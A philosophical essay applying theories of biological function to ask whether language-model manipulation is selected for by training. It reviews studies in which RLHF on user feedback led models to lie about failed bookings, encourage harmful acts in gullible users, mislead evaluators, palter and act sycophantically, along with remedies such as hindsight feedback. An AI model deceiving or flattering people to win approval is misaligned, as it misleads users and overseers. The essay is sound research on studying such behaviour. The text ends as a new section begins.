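Blocking an influence separates causes from things that merely accompany them, but it helps much less with Neander's problem, in which every candidate is a cause. In her example, selection in an antelope population favoured an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The altered form increased the antelopes' oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture, became healthier and had more offspring. Preventing any of these steps would have removed the advantage.

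Artiga points out that frogs with this detector would have starved if flies had not looked like dark moving specks, and also if the specks had not been nutritious. Sober's method can show that the colour of the balls made no difference, but it was never meant for choosing between two properties that both made a difference.

The false answer about the bridge has the same structure. Its firm wording makes the rater believe the date, so she thinks the reply is helpful and approves it, which produces the reward. Giving her an answer key would remove the wording's advantage by preventing the false belief, but a broken thumbs-up button would remove it too. So it may seem arbitrary to say that the answer was selected for misleading people rather than simply for earning reward.

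#### Only the nearest effect

Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, hold, like Krstić, that a trait's function is only its most immediate selected effect. On their view, circulating the blood is a function of the whole circulatory system, not of the heart. They argue that if more distant effects also counted as functions, the heart, the liver and the lungs would all have the function of keeping us alive, and we would lose track of what each contributes. They also point out that when a car won't start, every part of the engine is failing to make the car go, but a mechanic needs to know which part is failing at its own job.

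An attractive consequence of this view is that misleading the rater is a better candidate than earning reward for the function of this kind of answer. Every reply that training favours earns reward, just as every healthy organ helps to keep the animal alive, so earning reward doesn't identify what a particular reply does. Misleading the rater is specific to such answers and comes earlier in the chain of effects that leads to reward.

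By the same reasoning, though, perhaps the answer's function is only to sound sure, because it misleads people *by* sounding sure. One can reply that sounding sure is a feature of the wording, and that the wording's first effect on anyone is to make her believe the date. But Fagerberg and Garson also say that a heart can pump more or less on its own but needs blood vessels to circulate blood. Similarly, an answer can mislead only if someone believes it. Their view supports a manipulative function if we start the chain of effects with the effect on the reader, but it doesn't clearly require us to start there.

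#### A hierarchy of functions

Neander counts every step as a function, with each step serving the next. The frog detects dark specks *in order to* catch flies, and catches flies in order to eat. But only the most specific function determines whether a part is malfunctioning. If a mammal's fallopian tubes are blocked, she cannot conceive, but biologists don't conclude that her ovaries are malfunctioning.

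In these terms, the false answer has the *proximate function* of making the rater believe the date and the *ultimate function* of winning approval. This is the clearest support for calling its function manipulative. The two-part definition requires only that misleading be part of the reason a behaviour persists, not that it be the behaviour's final purpose. A swindler's lies are manipulative even though his ultimate aim is money.

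The hierarchy also excludes some effects that matter greatly to the victim. The nurse gave her thumbs-up after reading the flattering reply, and signed the ruinous lease later. If the company never used her signature, or anyone else's, as feedback, getting people to sign leases was not a function of the flattery. Its manipulative function, if it had one, was to make people feel clever and forget their doubts while they decided whether to give a thumbs-up.

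Much of the argument about frogs concerns the further question of what a frog's brain state *represents*. Millikan thinks it represents food, because the frog's feeding system needs food. Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eye cannot detect nutritional value and so cannot have been selected for detecting it. The functional account of manipulation doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns a reply's effect on people, and a reply can have that effect whether or not the model represents their beliefs.

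#### Accepting some indeterminacy

Perhaps nothing in nature determines a single correct description. Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, argue that the indeterminacy is real but harmless, because different sciences need different descriptions. A neuroanatomist might say that the frog detects dark specks, while an ecologist might say that it detects flies.

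Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, defends a similar conclusion about what the frog represents. He compares the indeterminacy to vagueness, which we already accept in language without concluding that words are meaningless. He also argues that philosophers have failed to agree even on which answer a successful theory should give in the frog's case, and that the best explanation is that there is no single correct answer.

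Fagerberg and Garson object that if the right description depends on our interests, we cannot use functions to settle disputes. They are thinking of medicine, where some philosophers define disease by biological malfunction partly to rule out abuses like the Soviet diagnosis of dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". Chatbots raise a similar worry. A company could say that the function of a false answer is to satisfy customers, a regulator could say that it is to mislead them, and both might be right.

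Accepting both descriptions does little harm in this case, because they are compatible. The answer satisfies people by misleading them, and the company's description leaves out how. A warm tone can be a harder case. It may please raters and also make them a little less critical. If both effects contribute to their approval and no experiment can separate them, it may be indeterminate whether the warmth has a manipulative function.

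## Do training experiments show manipulation being selected?

Researchers have often found that language models flatter or mislead people more after training than before, but the increase could be a by-product. Training selects *for* misleading people only if the effect on their beliefs or choices helps earn the reward. In most of these experiments, another language model also plays the user, and a model imitating gullible people may reward things that real people don't.

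Nearly all the training experiments use small models with public weights, much weaker than the best models of 2026. The experiments can show what a certain kind of feedback does to a model, but they are a poor guide to how often commercial chatbots mislead people.

### Training on simulated approval

The experiment closest to the nurse's chatbot comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A training algorithm then made replies like the approved ones more likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They used four settings:

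- **Therapy.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- **Politics.** The user asks a loaded question and approves of agreement.
- **Booking.** The chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this and tends to disapprove of hearing about it.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If he goes ahead, the simulation gives him a good experience, which can raise his ratings of the chatbot's later replies.

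Harmful behaviour increased in all four settings, often within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political views, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the risks of smoking. The Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, showed similar increases.

Whether the influence on users caused the reward depends on the setting. In the therapy and politics settings, users already wanted encouragement or agreement, so a reply could earn approval just by supplying it. The reply may also have strengthened their views, but the approval didn't depend on that. Training increased a harmful behaviour in these two settings, but it may have selected that behaviour only because it pleased users.

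In the booking setting, the lie earns approval because the user believes it. The link between misleading the user and being rewarded is more direct in the advice setting, because the chatbot benefits only if the user acts. Leaving out the risks raised its ratings by changing what users chose to do. Both settings support the claim that training selected for misleading people, but only within simulations whose rules the researchers wrote. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic.

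#### Harm for two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues also repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user, since not everyone who talks to a chatbot therapist would realistically reward bad advice. "Gameable" users came with a description that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The others came across as independent and gave more sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It replied differently to two messages that differed only in the user's character. The result also held when the descriptions didn't say that gameable users were gullible.

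An invented calculation shows how such a small group can matter. Suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of candid advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 20% of the time and of candid advice 80% of the time. The average approval is then

- 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 80% = 79.0% if the chatbot is candid with everyone, and
- 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 80% = 80.2% if it encourages only the gameable users.

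A company watching its average rating would hardly notice the difference. But training mainly compares the model's replies to gameable users with its other replies to gameable users, and among those, encouragement scores 60 points higher.

In this comparison, the harmful encouragement spread only where users rewarded it, so the users' reactions explain the habit. If training had simply worn away the model's earlier safety training, the model should have encouraged everyone. It is still unclear whether gameable users approved because the encouragement had influenced them or because they had wanted it all along.

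#### Two attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the added examples improved the models' scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so anyone relying on those tests could miss the problem.

They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then began talking users out of booking at all, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. We would expect this if training was selecting for ways to avoid admitting the error, since another way that brought the same approval became more common once the first was blocked.

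Williams and colleagues also had a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually arrives at its reply. They also hadn't used written reasoning during training, so these justifications can't be why harmful encouragement became more common.

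### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), real people judged model outputs on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long text by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

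The table gives the share of *wrong* outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

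After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were rarely more correct. Wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators tried. The evaluators spent at least as long on these outputs as on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the higher approval.

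These evaluators were real people, but they didn't supply the reward, so their mistakes show that the trained behaviour misleads people but can't have caused it. In the programming task, a program checked the code, so nobody was misled during training. The researchers chose easy tests because their evaluators also relied on easy tests, and the reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63). The reward is therefore a realistic stand-in for a hurried human judge. Strictly, though, training selected programs for passing two tests, and their effect on the evaluators was a by-product.

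The two question-answering versions come closer to selection by people, because their reward models were trained on human judgements. If the judges preferred some arguments because those arguments fooled them, their mistakes would have contributed to the selection, but the study doesn't establish that this happened.

Wen and colleagues partly tested the cause by training the models again with a reward for actual correctness and having people judge a subset of the outputs. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than under the original rewards, so the flaws in those rewards seem to matter. But in the question-answering task, the new reward didn't depend on the argument, and the resulting arguments were so unconvincing that evaluators often said they were unsure. The comparison shows that rewarding a persuasive appearance makes wrong answers more persuasive,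 but not how much of the original reward came from misleading anyone.

#### The missing stories

A later attempt to build on this study found problems with its training setup. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut the texts so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to roughly 87% of the questions. The reward models were never given the text at all, so they couldn't have recognised a correct answer. Training could therefore improve little except how good the argument sounded.

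When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, accuracy fell slightly during training while the reward went up. They then gave the whole text to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training in the version with general chatbot preferences.

This failed replication deserves weight, but it covers only one of the three versions. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so we don't know whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes would fool more people than before. More than one of their changes to the set-up affected the result. When they cut the texts short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen's group replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

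Both results make sense if training is a kind of selection, because selection can only favour the best available alternative. A persuasive falsehood does well when the model can't produce the truth or the judge giving the reward can't recognise it. If the model can find the right answer and the judge can check it, a correct answer may earn more reward. The original experiment shows what can happen in the first situation, but its set-up made that situation much more common than readers would have assumed.

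Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger, and say that optimising for *user* feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. Their criticism concerns feedback from paid raters.

### Feedback before and after the outcome

A more direct way to test whether misleading people earns the reward is to change what they know when they give it, as with the answer key in the bridge example. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *RLHS*. A simulated shopper asks a chatbot about three products, whose features are listed in a table that only the chatbot can see. The shopper then buys one product or nothing, and compares the service with that in another conversation.

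In the ordinary version, the shopper gives this feedback right after the conversation. In the *hindsight* version, she first learns how the purchase turned out, for example whether the television really has the 8K resolution she asked for. The researchers scored each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's.

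Suppose the cheapest television doesn't have 8K resolution, and the shopper thinks there is a probability p that it does. Before she buys it, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

If the chatbot falsely says that the television has 8K, and this raises p from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected score rises from −0.4 to +0.8, so she buys it and leaves a good rating. If she instead rates the chatbot after the television arrives, the purchase is worth −1 to her, whatever she was told. An honest chatbot would have led her to buy nothing, which scores 0, so the lie scores higher than honesty only under immediate feedback.

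The training runs followed the same pattern. With immediate feedback, shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of their purchases fell. In the main experiment, that value fell below zero, so on average shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight, satisfaction and real value rose together. In one example, none of the products had 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

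With hindsight feedback, a chatbot can still mislead a shopper during the conversation, but it is no longer rewarded for doing so, while honest advice still is. The comparison with immediate feedback is therefore good evidence that immediate feedback had selected for raising people's hopes, whether or not the hopes were justified. Of all these experiments, it gives the strongest support for "selected for misleading".

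The experiment has two weaknesses. Training on hindsight penalizes false claims rather than merely not rewarding them, so we can't tell how common they would have been if they had earned nothing. Also, a language model both played the shopper and predicted the outcomes. The researchers tested the remedy in an online study with real participants, who made better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on hindsight. However, these participants' reactions weren't used to train the model.

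#### Indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), from the same group, looked more closely at how immediate feedback had changed the group's models. *Machine Bullshit* takes its term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for its truth. The researchers gave a Llama-3-8B model 3,600 shopping cases and recorded how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

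| What the model's information said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Perhaps training had only confused the model about the products. To check, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the same features and took the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its belief. They then compared beliefs with claims in a "Bullshit Index":

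index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

The index is 0 when a model's claims depend entirely on its beliefs, whether it says what it believes or consistently lies, and 1 when its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. After RLHF, the index rose by about 0.29. The model's claims had changed much more than its beliefs, so confusion isn't the main explanation for the rise.

The index alone can't show that the claims had a manipulative function. It measures how loosely claims follow beliefs, and many training histories could weaken that link. The trained model had nearly acquired a habit of saying yes, and in a third of the cases yes was the honest answer. The hindsight experiment provides the missing evidence by showing that, when the product lacked the feature, saying yes was rewarded only as long as the customer hadn't found out. So it seems reasonable to say that the habit has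 a manipulative function in those cases and not in the others, as Krstić's idea of functions in a context would allow.

Outright falsehood increased, and *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, also became much more common. An example is praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks. Checking only whether each sentence is true would miss this. Paltering also became more harmful. In a statistical comparison that held the other kinds of bullshit fixed, it lowered the value of a purchase by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards.

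### Rewarding what the listener comes to believe

Developers can also make the listener's beliefs part of the reward, so they don't have to wait for an outcome. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. In one of its four tasks, a model playing a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house. After each message, another model estimates what the buyer now believes about the house, such as whether it has a garage. The seller's *belief misalignment* score is the distance between these beliefs and the facts.

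The researchers compared belief misalignment with several older measures, including one that adds up how much the buyer's beliefs change. That measure would rate the teacher who fills half-litre cups from a jug as highly deceptive, because it also counts changes towards the truth. Belief misalignment takes account of whether the beliefs end up further from the truth, and it agreed better with human judgements of deception than any other measure they tried.

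They then trained a model over whole conversations with simulated listeners, rewarding lower deception. It was 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models. By design, the reward depended on the model's influence on the listener, so any selection favoured leaving listeners well informed. Together with the hindsight result, this suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce misleading behaviour, and that a lot depends on whether creating a false belief can earn reward.

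The same study found that models trained with RLHF were deceptive at an average rate of 43%. These were finished models, which differ in many ways besides their training, so the rate doesn't show that RLHF makes models deceptive.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also tested finished models. They had 18 models play simple games in which a player can tell the other player what it has chosen. All the models misreported their choices in some conditions, and they generally did so more often where it would benefit them. In one condition, the other player had already moved, so the message could have no influence. Comparisons like these can show that a model's behaviour depends on what lying would achieve at the time. A model could become sensitive to this by working out the game, or from the many stories about liars in its pre-training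 text. Taylor and Bergen cite Krstić's functional account, but they test whether a false message would help the model carry out its present instructions, not whether past successes explain why the model sends such messages.

### How much do people's preferences add?

The rewards considered so far came from simulated users, programs or models of people's judgements. Research on *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has examined real people's choices. Much of it builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They took pairs of replies from a data set used to train assistant models, described each reply by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected which reply people preferred. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer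 a reply that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful replies.

So real people do reward agreement to some extent, but like the raters who had already guessed 1887, they may do so without being misled.

Agreeing with the user can also be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three human preference datasets and takes into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and validation often had its largest advantages where agreement was appropriate. The pressure towards unwarranted agreement seems to be limited to parts of the data.

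If the pressure is weak, preference training should add little sycophancy, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three small models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training, and gave every copy three tests. In one, the user disputes the model's correct answers; in another, the user states an opinion before asking for the model's; and in the third, the user asks for personal advice. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

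The opinion test gave the results below. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%.

| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Preference training had its largest effect on this test in Tülu 3, where it accounts for only about 7 of the final 93 points. Under the two-part definition, the rest has no manipulative function that comes from preference training, however harmful it may be.

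The preference data did select to some extent for sycophancy, or for something that accompanies it, but this made little difference to the outcome. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside each model that goes with sycophantic answers, and used it to score the training data. In all three preference data sets, the preferred replies scored higher on average than the rejected ones.

The result also doesn't contradict the experiments with simulated users. Williams's and Liang's groups trained models on narrow tasks in which misleading someone was an easy way to earn approval, and showed that such feedback can select for misleading behavior. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary preference data, in which most comparisons probably offer no such opportunity. A company that trains on its own customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could resemble either case, depending on what its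 customers ask and what they can check.

However, larger models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had also been through preference training. That earlier training may have selected for some of the sycophancy, which these three models may then have learned by imitation.

OLMo 3 shows the largest late increase in the opinion test, and the hardest to explain. Its score rose by 11.7 points in the last stage of training, after preference training had ended. This stage uses reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, which rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. It isn't obvious why that should make a model agree more with a user's politics. Yang and colleagues could not score the data for this stage because the developers release only the prompts and rewards, not the replies, and the cause remains unknown. Agreeing with users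 may have earned reward in some way nobody has noticed, or it may have been a side effect of another change to the weights that did.

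## Can a tactic that never appeared in training have a manipulative function?

Selection acts only on behaviour that has already occurred, but a chatbot's reply is usually new. Suppose a man asks a chatbot trained on user approval whether to sell his late brother's boat. The chatbot tells him to keep it, and he objects that he can't afford the mooring. It replies that his brother trusted him with the boat and asks whether he wants to be the one who let it go. He feels ashamed, drops the objection and gives a thumbs-up.

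This appeal to guilt bypasses his reasoning, since it would work just as well whether or not he could afford the mooring. But no reply in training mentioned a boat or a brother. The historical explanatory condition requires earlier instances that had the same influence, and it isn't obvious that there were any.

### What has the function?

Whether there were earlier instances depends on whether we think the function belongs to a single reply, a type of reply, the model's whole policy, or some mechanism inside the model.

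The reply occurred only once, so it has no selection history of its own. If having a function required such a history, almost nothing a chatbot writes would have a function, including the flattery the nurse received.

A type of reply can have a history only if we define it broadly enough. "Guilt about a brother's boat" is too narrow to have one. "Replies that win approval" has a long history, but that type also includes honest advice. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, proposes describing a function in the most general terms that explain how the thing works. She uses Sober's example of fruit flies that develop thicker skins over many generations in great heat. The skins would keep out cold in the same way, so their function is insulation, not just protection from heat.

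By this rule, the boat appeal belongs with earlier replies that worked the same way. If the chatbot won approval in training by telling users that they would disappoint their mothers or let down their teams, the boat appeal is the same tactic applied to a new subject. Honest warnings belong to a different type because they won approval by giving users a reason.

The whole policy is too broad to call manipulative, even though it is what training changes. It covers every reply to every possible message, so calling it manipulative would condemn its honest warnings along with its guilt trips.

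A mechanism inside the model is the most promising explanation for new tactics, because it can stay the same while the tactics it produces vary. But researchers may be unable to find it, or it may not be a distinct part of the network. Many AI systems also combine a language model with other components, such as a memory or a planning module. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system carries meaning, and suggest that different parts may acquire it through different histories. The same question applies to functions, because a planning module that nobody trained on approval might select the appeal to guilt, and a language model trained on approval might only put it into words.

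### The chameleon's skin

Millikan developed her notion of a *derived function* for new products of old mechanisms. Her standard example is the chameleon, whose skin changes colour to match its background. Suppose natural selection favoured the mechanism that does this because it hid chameleons from predators. (Real chameleons also change colour to court mates, and *Flap necked chameleons change colour to match their background* (Major et al., 2025) says it remains unclear how much they do so for camouflage.) If a chameleon sits on a pattern that no chameleon has ever sat on, its skin takes on a new pattern, which still has the function of hiding it.

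Similarly, an adding machine's function is to return the sum of whatever numbers it receives, so it is supposed to return 138 for 59 plus 79 even if nobody has ever entered those numbers. Millikan calls this a *relational function*, meaning a function of producing something that stands in a certain relation to something else. On a brown branch, the chameleon's mechanism is supposed to turn the skin brown, and the brown skin has the derived function of hiding the animal. Brown has no function by itself, since a brown chameleon on a green leaf would be easy to see.

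Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, states the conditions more exactly. In simplified form, a product has the derived function of causing some effect if

1. the mechanism that made the product already has the function of causing that effect,
2. the mechanism causes the effect by first making the product, and
3. it made this product in roughly the way it normally does.

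Suppose that training favoured a mechanism that picks out something a user feels responsible for and makes disagreement feel like a betrayal of it. The mechanism composes an appeal, the appeal makes the user feel guilty, and the guilt leads to approval. If each step helps to explain why training kept the mechanism, the boat appeal inherits the function of making the man feel guilty. The appeal is then manipulative the first time the chatbot uses it, and would be even if it had not affected him. The definition requires earlier instances, and these are the earlier times the mechanism operated, whatever words it produced.

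A tactic that never appeared in training can have a manipulative function only if the model learned something general. Millikan notes that an adding machine that looked up every answer in an enormous table would have no general way of adding, and so no correct relational description. A chatbot might likewise have learned only to mention mothers to some users and teams to others. The company could test this by replacing the boat in the man's message with other things that never came up in training, such as a promise to a choir, and checking whether the appeal changes to match. Williams and colleagues' model learned to fit its tactic to the user's character, encouraging harmful behaviour only in gullible users, but the experiment had only two kinds of user, so a table with two entries could explain the result.

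### Mechanisms selected for something else

Roloff's first condition is often the hardest to meet. Roloff accepts that the first occurrence of a trait has no function unless a mechanism with a suitable function produced it. Suppose training rewarded only flattery, and the chatbot then tries to make a user feel guilty because he distrusts compliments. If training favoured a general capacity to find whatever feeling would override a user's doubts, the appeal to guilt has a manipulative function, just as a chameleon's new colour can have the function of camouflage. The appeal has no such function if training favoured only a habit of praising people, since it is then more like a new mutation.

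We can't tell from the record of rewards which description is right, because flattery earned approval according to both. We would need to know how the model produces its appeals, and whether the same process produces flattery and appeals to guilt.

In other cases, the mechanism may have been useful for honest reasons. Suppose careful raters rewarded the chatbot for noticing what users cared about, because this made its advice better. The same sensitivity could lead it to mention the dead brother in a way that shames the man. The remark inherits the function of giving good advice from this mechanism, so the shame is an accident or a failure. Millikan gives the example of a man who chases a wild turkey and happens to find a honey tree. The chase brings him food, as hunting is supposed to, but not in the way hunting normally does.

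The same difficulty arises for a model that has only been pre-trained to predict text. It might combine patterns from novels and family letters into a new guilt trip, even though its training never depended on whether a reader felt guilty.

#### Inheriting the wrong function

Derived functions can even make manipulation look like a failed attempt to help. The company set up its training procedure to produce helpful replies. If this purpose gives the procedure a function, the mechanisms it produces might inherit the function of helping, and so might their replies. The boat appeal would then be a reply that fails to perform its function of helping.

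Roloff's discussion of drugs shows why this is a serious possibility. Dopamine normally reinforces behaviour that led to a reward, but drugs such as nicotine raise it directly. Garson and David Papineau argue that an addict's habit therefore has a function, seeking the drug, that doesn't derive from the normal working of the learning system. Roloff replies that the habit can still have derived functions, because the learning system produced it in something close to the normal way, which is all the third condition requires. A training procedure that rewards flattery as if it were help seems to be a similar case.

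But Roloff doesn't reject functions of Garson's kind, which come from selection within a lifetime, and says an item can have them with or without derived functions. The mechanism behind the boat appeal could therefore have two functions. It inherits the function of helping from the engineers' purpose. It also has the function of making people feel guilty, because their approval reinforced the mechanism. Only the second function makes the boat appeal manipulative. Derived functions can extend a history of manipulation to new cases, but they can't create that history if training never selected for manipulation.

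### Old words in a new appeal

The words in a new reply also have a history. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) uses Millikan's theory of language to argue that language models' outputs are meaningful. On that theory, people keep using a word or grammatical form because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. For example, the function of a statement's grammatical form is to give hearers true beliefs. A word has meaning on a particular occasion if its function helps explain why it was reproduced then. An ant's track that happens to spell out a sentence doesn't meet this test. Grindrod thinks a large language model's output does, because pre-training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word.

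*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues instead that only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can determine which of many possible meanings an expression has. This matters less for manipulation than it may seem, because the man takes the words about his brother in their ordinary sense and feels ashamed whether or not the output has meaning.

Even if Grindrod is right, the words' functions don't make the appeal manipulative. Their history explains how the man can understand a sentence that nobody has written before, but not why the chatbot chose it for him when he objected. Millikan's account also concerns uses of language that benefit both sides, whereas a guilt trip exploits the hearer's normal response, much as the *Photuris* firefly exploits courtship. "Your brother trusted you" usually serves to inform someone. (A stock phrase such as "after all I've done for you" may have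 a manipulative history of its own among people, which raises the separate question of whether copies keep their functions.)

Grindrod also doubts that fine-tuning could turn meaningless outputs into meaningful ones, because it is a relatively marginal procedure and most of a model's abilities come from pre-training. This is a reasonable point about meaning, but a weaker objection to the idea that training can give outputs a manipulative function. Pre-training may teach a model to write guilt trips, while a small amount of further training determines whether it uses them on someone who disagrees.

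### Learning during a conversation

A model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but its behaviour still changes in response to what is said. If a prompt contains a few examples of a task, the model can often do the next one. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count it as genuine learning. They cite work suggesting that a model can do something like gradient descent as it processes the examples, without changing its weights. In their view, this could select patterns of activity that suit the task and give the model new functions, which would last only until it finished. They regard this argument as more speculative than the one from fine-tuning.

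Suppose the man talks to the chatbot about the boat for an hour. It tries a joke and then a list of reasons, but he gives in only when it mentions his brother. From then on, it mentions his brother whenever he objects. If it does so because the first mention worked, the later mentions have a manipulative function, even if nothing in training selected for manipulation. The chatbot is like Garson's infant, who keeps using the cry that brings its father. The first mention doesn't get a function this way, because no earlier mention had worked.

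The work that Coelho Mollo and Millière cite concerns models trained to continue sequences. It doesn't show that models learn from their listeners in this way, because fitting a pattern in a prompt is different from repeating whatever influenced a person. The chatbot might also mention the brother again because the conversation already contains several sentences about him. An experimenter could edit the transcript so that the man gives in after the joke and refuses when the chatbot mentions his brother. If the chatbot then jokes again, the man's reactions probably explain its choice. But it might still be using the transcript to predict what will work, which would fit the predictive reading of the explanatory condition better than the historical one.

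Derived functions could also cover the first mention. Millikan describes young sea otters, which learn what to eat from their mothers. If a mother eats sea urchins, what her pup learns has the derived function of making it collect and eat them, even though evolution favoured only a general tendency to eat what the mother eats. Similarly, if training had favoured a capacity to learn what sways each user, a tactic based on what the man said about his brother could have a manipulative function from the start.

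### Instructions to manipulate

Sometimes a new tactic gets its function from a person. Suppose a gym uses a chatbot to handle cancellations and instructs it to make members feel that they are letting their trainers down. A woman with a broken ankle tries to cancel, and the chatbot writes that her trainer has kept her place in the class and will be sad to see it empty. The wording is new, and training may never have rewarded the model for guilt trips. But the gym wanted her to feel guilty, and the chatbot wrote the reply because of the gym's instruction.

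Millikan's theory allows a tactic that never appeared in training to have a manipulative function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) says that an intention has the function of bringing about what is intended, and that her definition also covers artefacts and reasoned behaviour. The gym's message, like the swindler's failed pitch, is still manipulative if the woman sees through it.

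Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, wants a single definition of function that applies equally well to evolution and human intention. According to Roloff, Capraru objects that Millikan's direct and derived functions rest on different grounds. Roloff answers that derived functions only redescribe functions that already have a selection history. The two-part definition of manipulation doesn't depend on who is right, because it includes intention as an alternative source of function.

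The content of the instruction matters more. If the gym had said only "reduce cancellations", its intention would have given the replies the function of keeping members, which an honest offer to pause the membership until the ankle healed would have served equally well. The instruction alone wouldn't make a guilt trip manipulative, although the model's training or the rest of the conversation might. The purpose of a request matters too. A novelist who asks for a guilt-tripping letter wants to portray a character, but a man who asks for the same letter to send to his sister gives it the function of manipulating her.

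### Which new tactics are left out?

A new tactic can therefore have a manipulative function if it comes from a mechanism that training selected for manipulating people, if it repeats something that worked earlier in the conversation, or if someone asked for manipulation. A tactic that a model plans as manipulation may also qualify, if the plan counts as an intention. The functional account does not cover a tactic that a model produces for the first time as a side effect of being helpful or predicting text, even if it does as much damage as the others.

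Such a tactic may soon fall under the account. If the man's thumbs-up goes into the next round of training and makes similar appeals more common because they shame people into agreeing, later appeals will have the training history that the one he received lacked.

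## Does a copied or distilled model keep the function?

The company whose chatbot flattered the nurse might sell a copy of the weights to a bank. The copy flatters people as often as the original does, but the bank's customers have never rewarded it for doing so. On a functional account, whether the copy's flattery is still manipulative depends on how much the theory of function relies on the past. Philosophers have tested such theories by imagining a creature with no past.

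### Swampman

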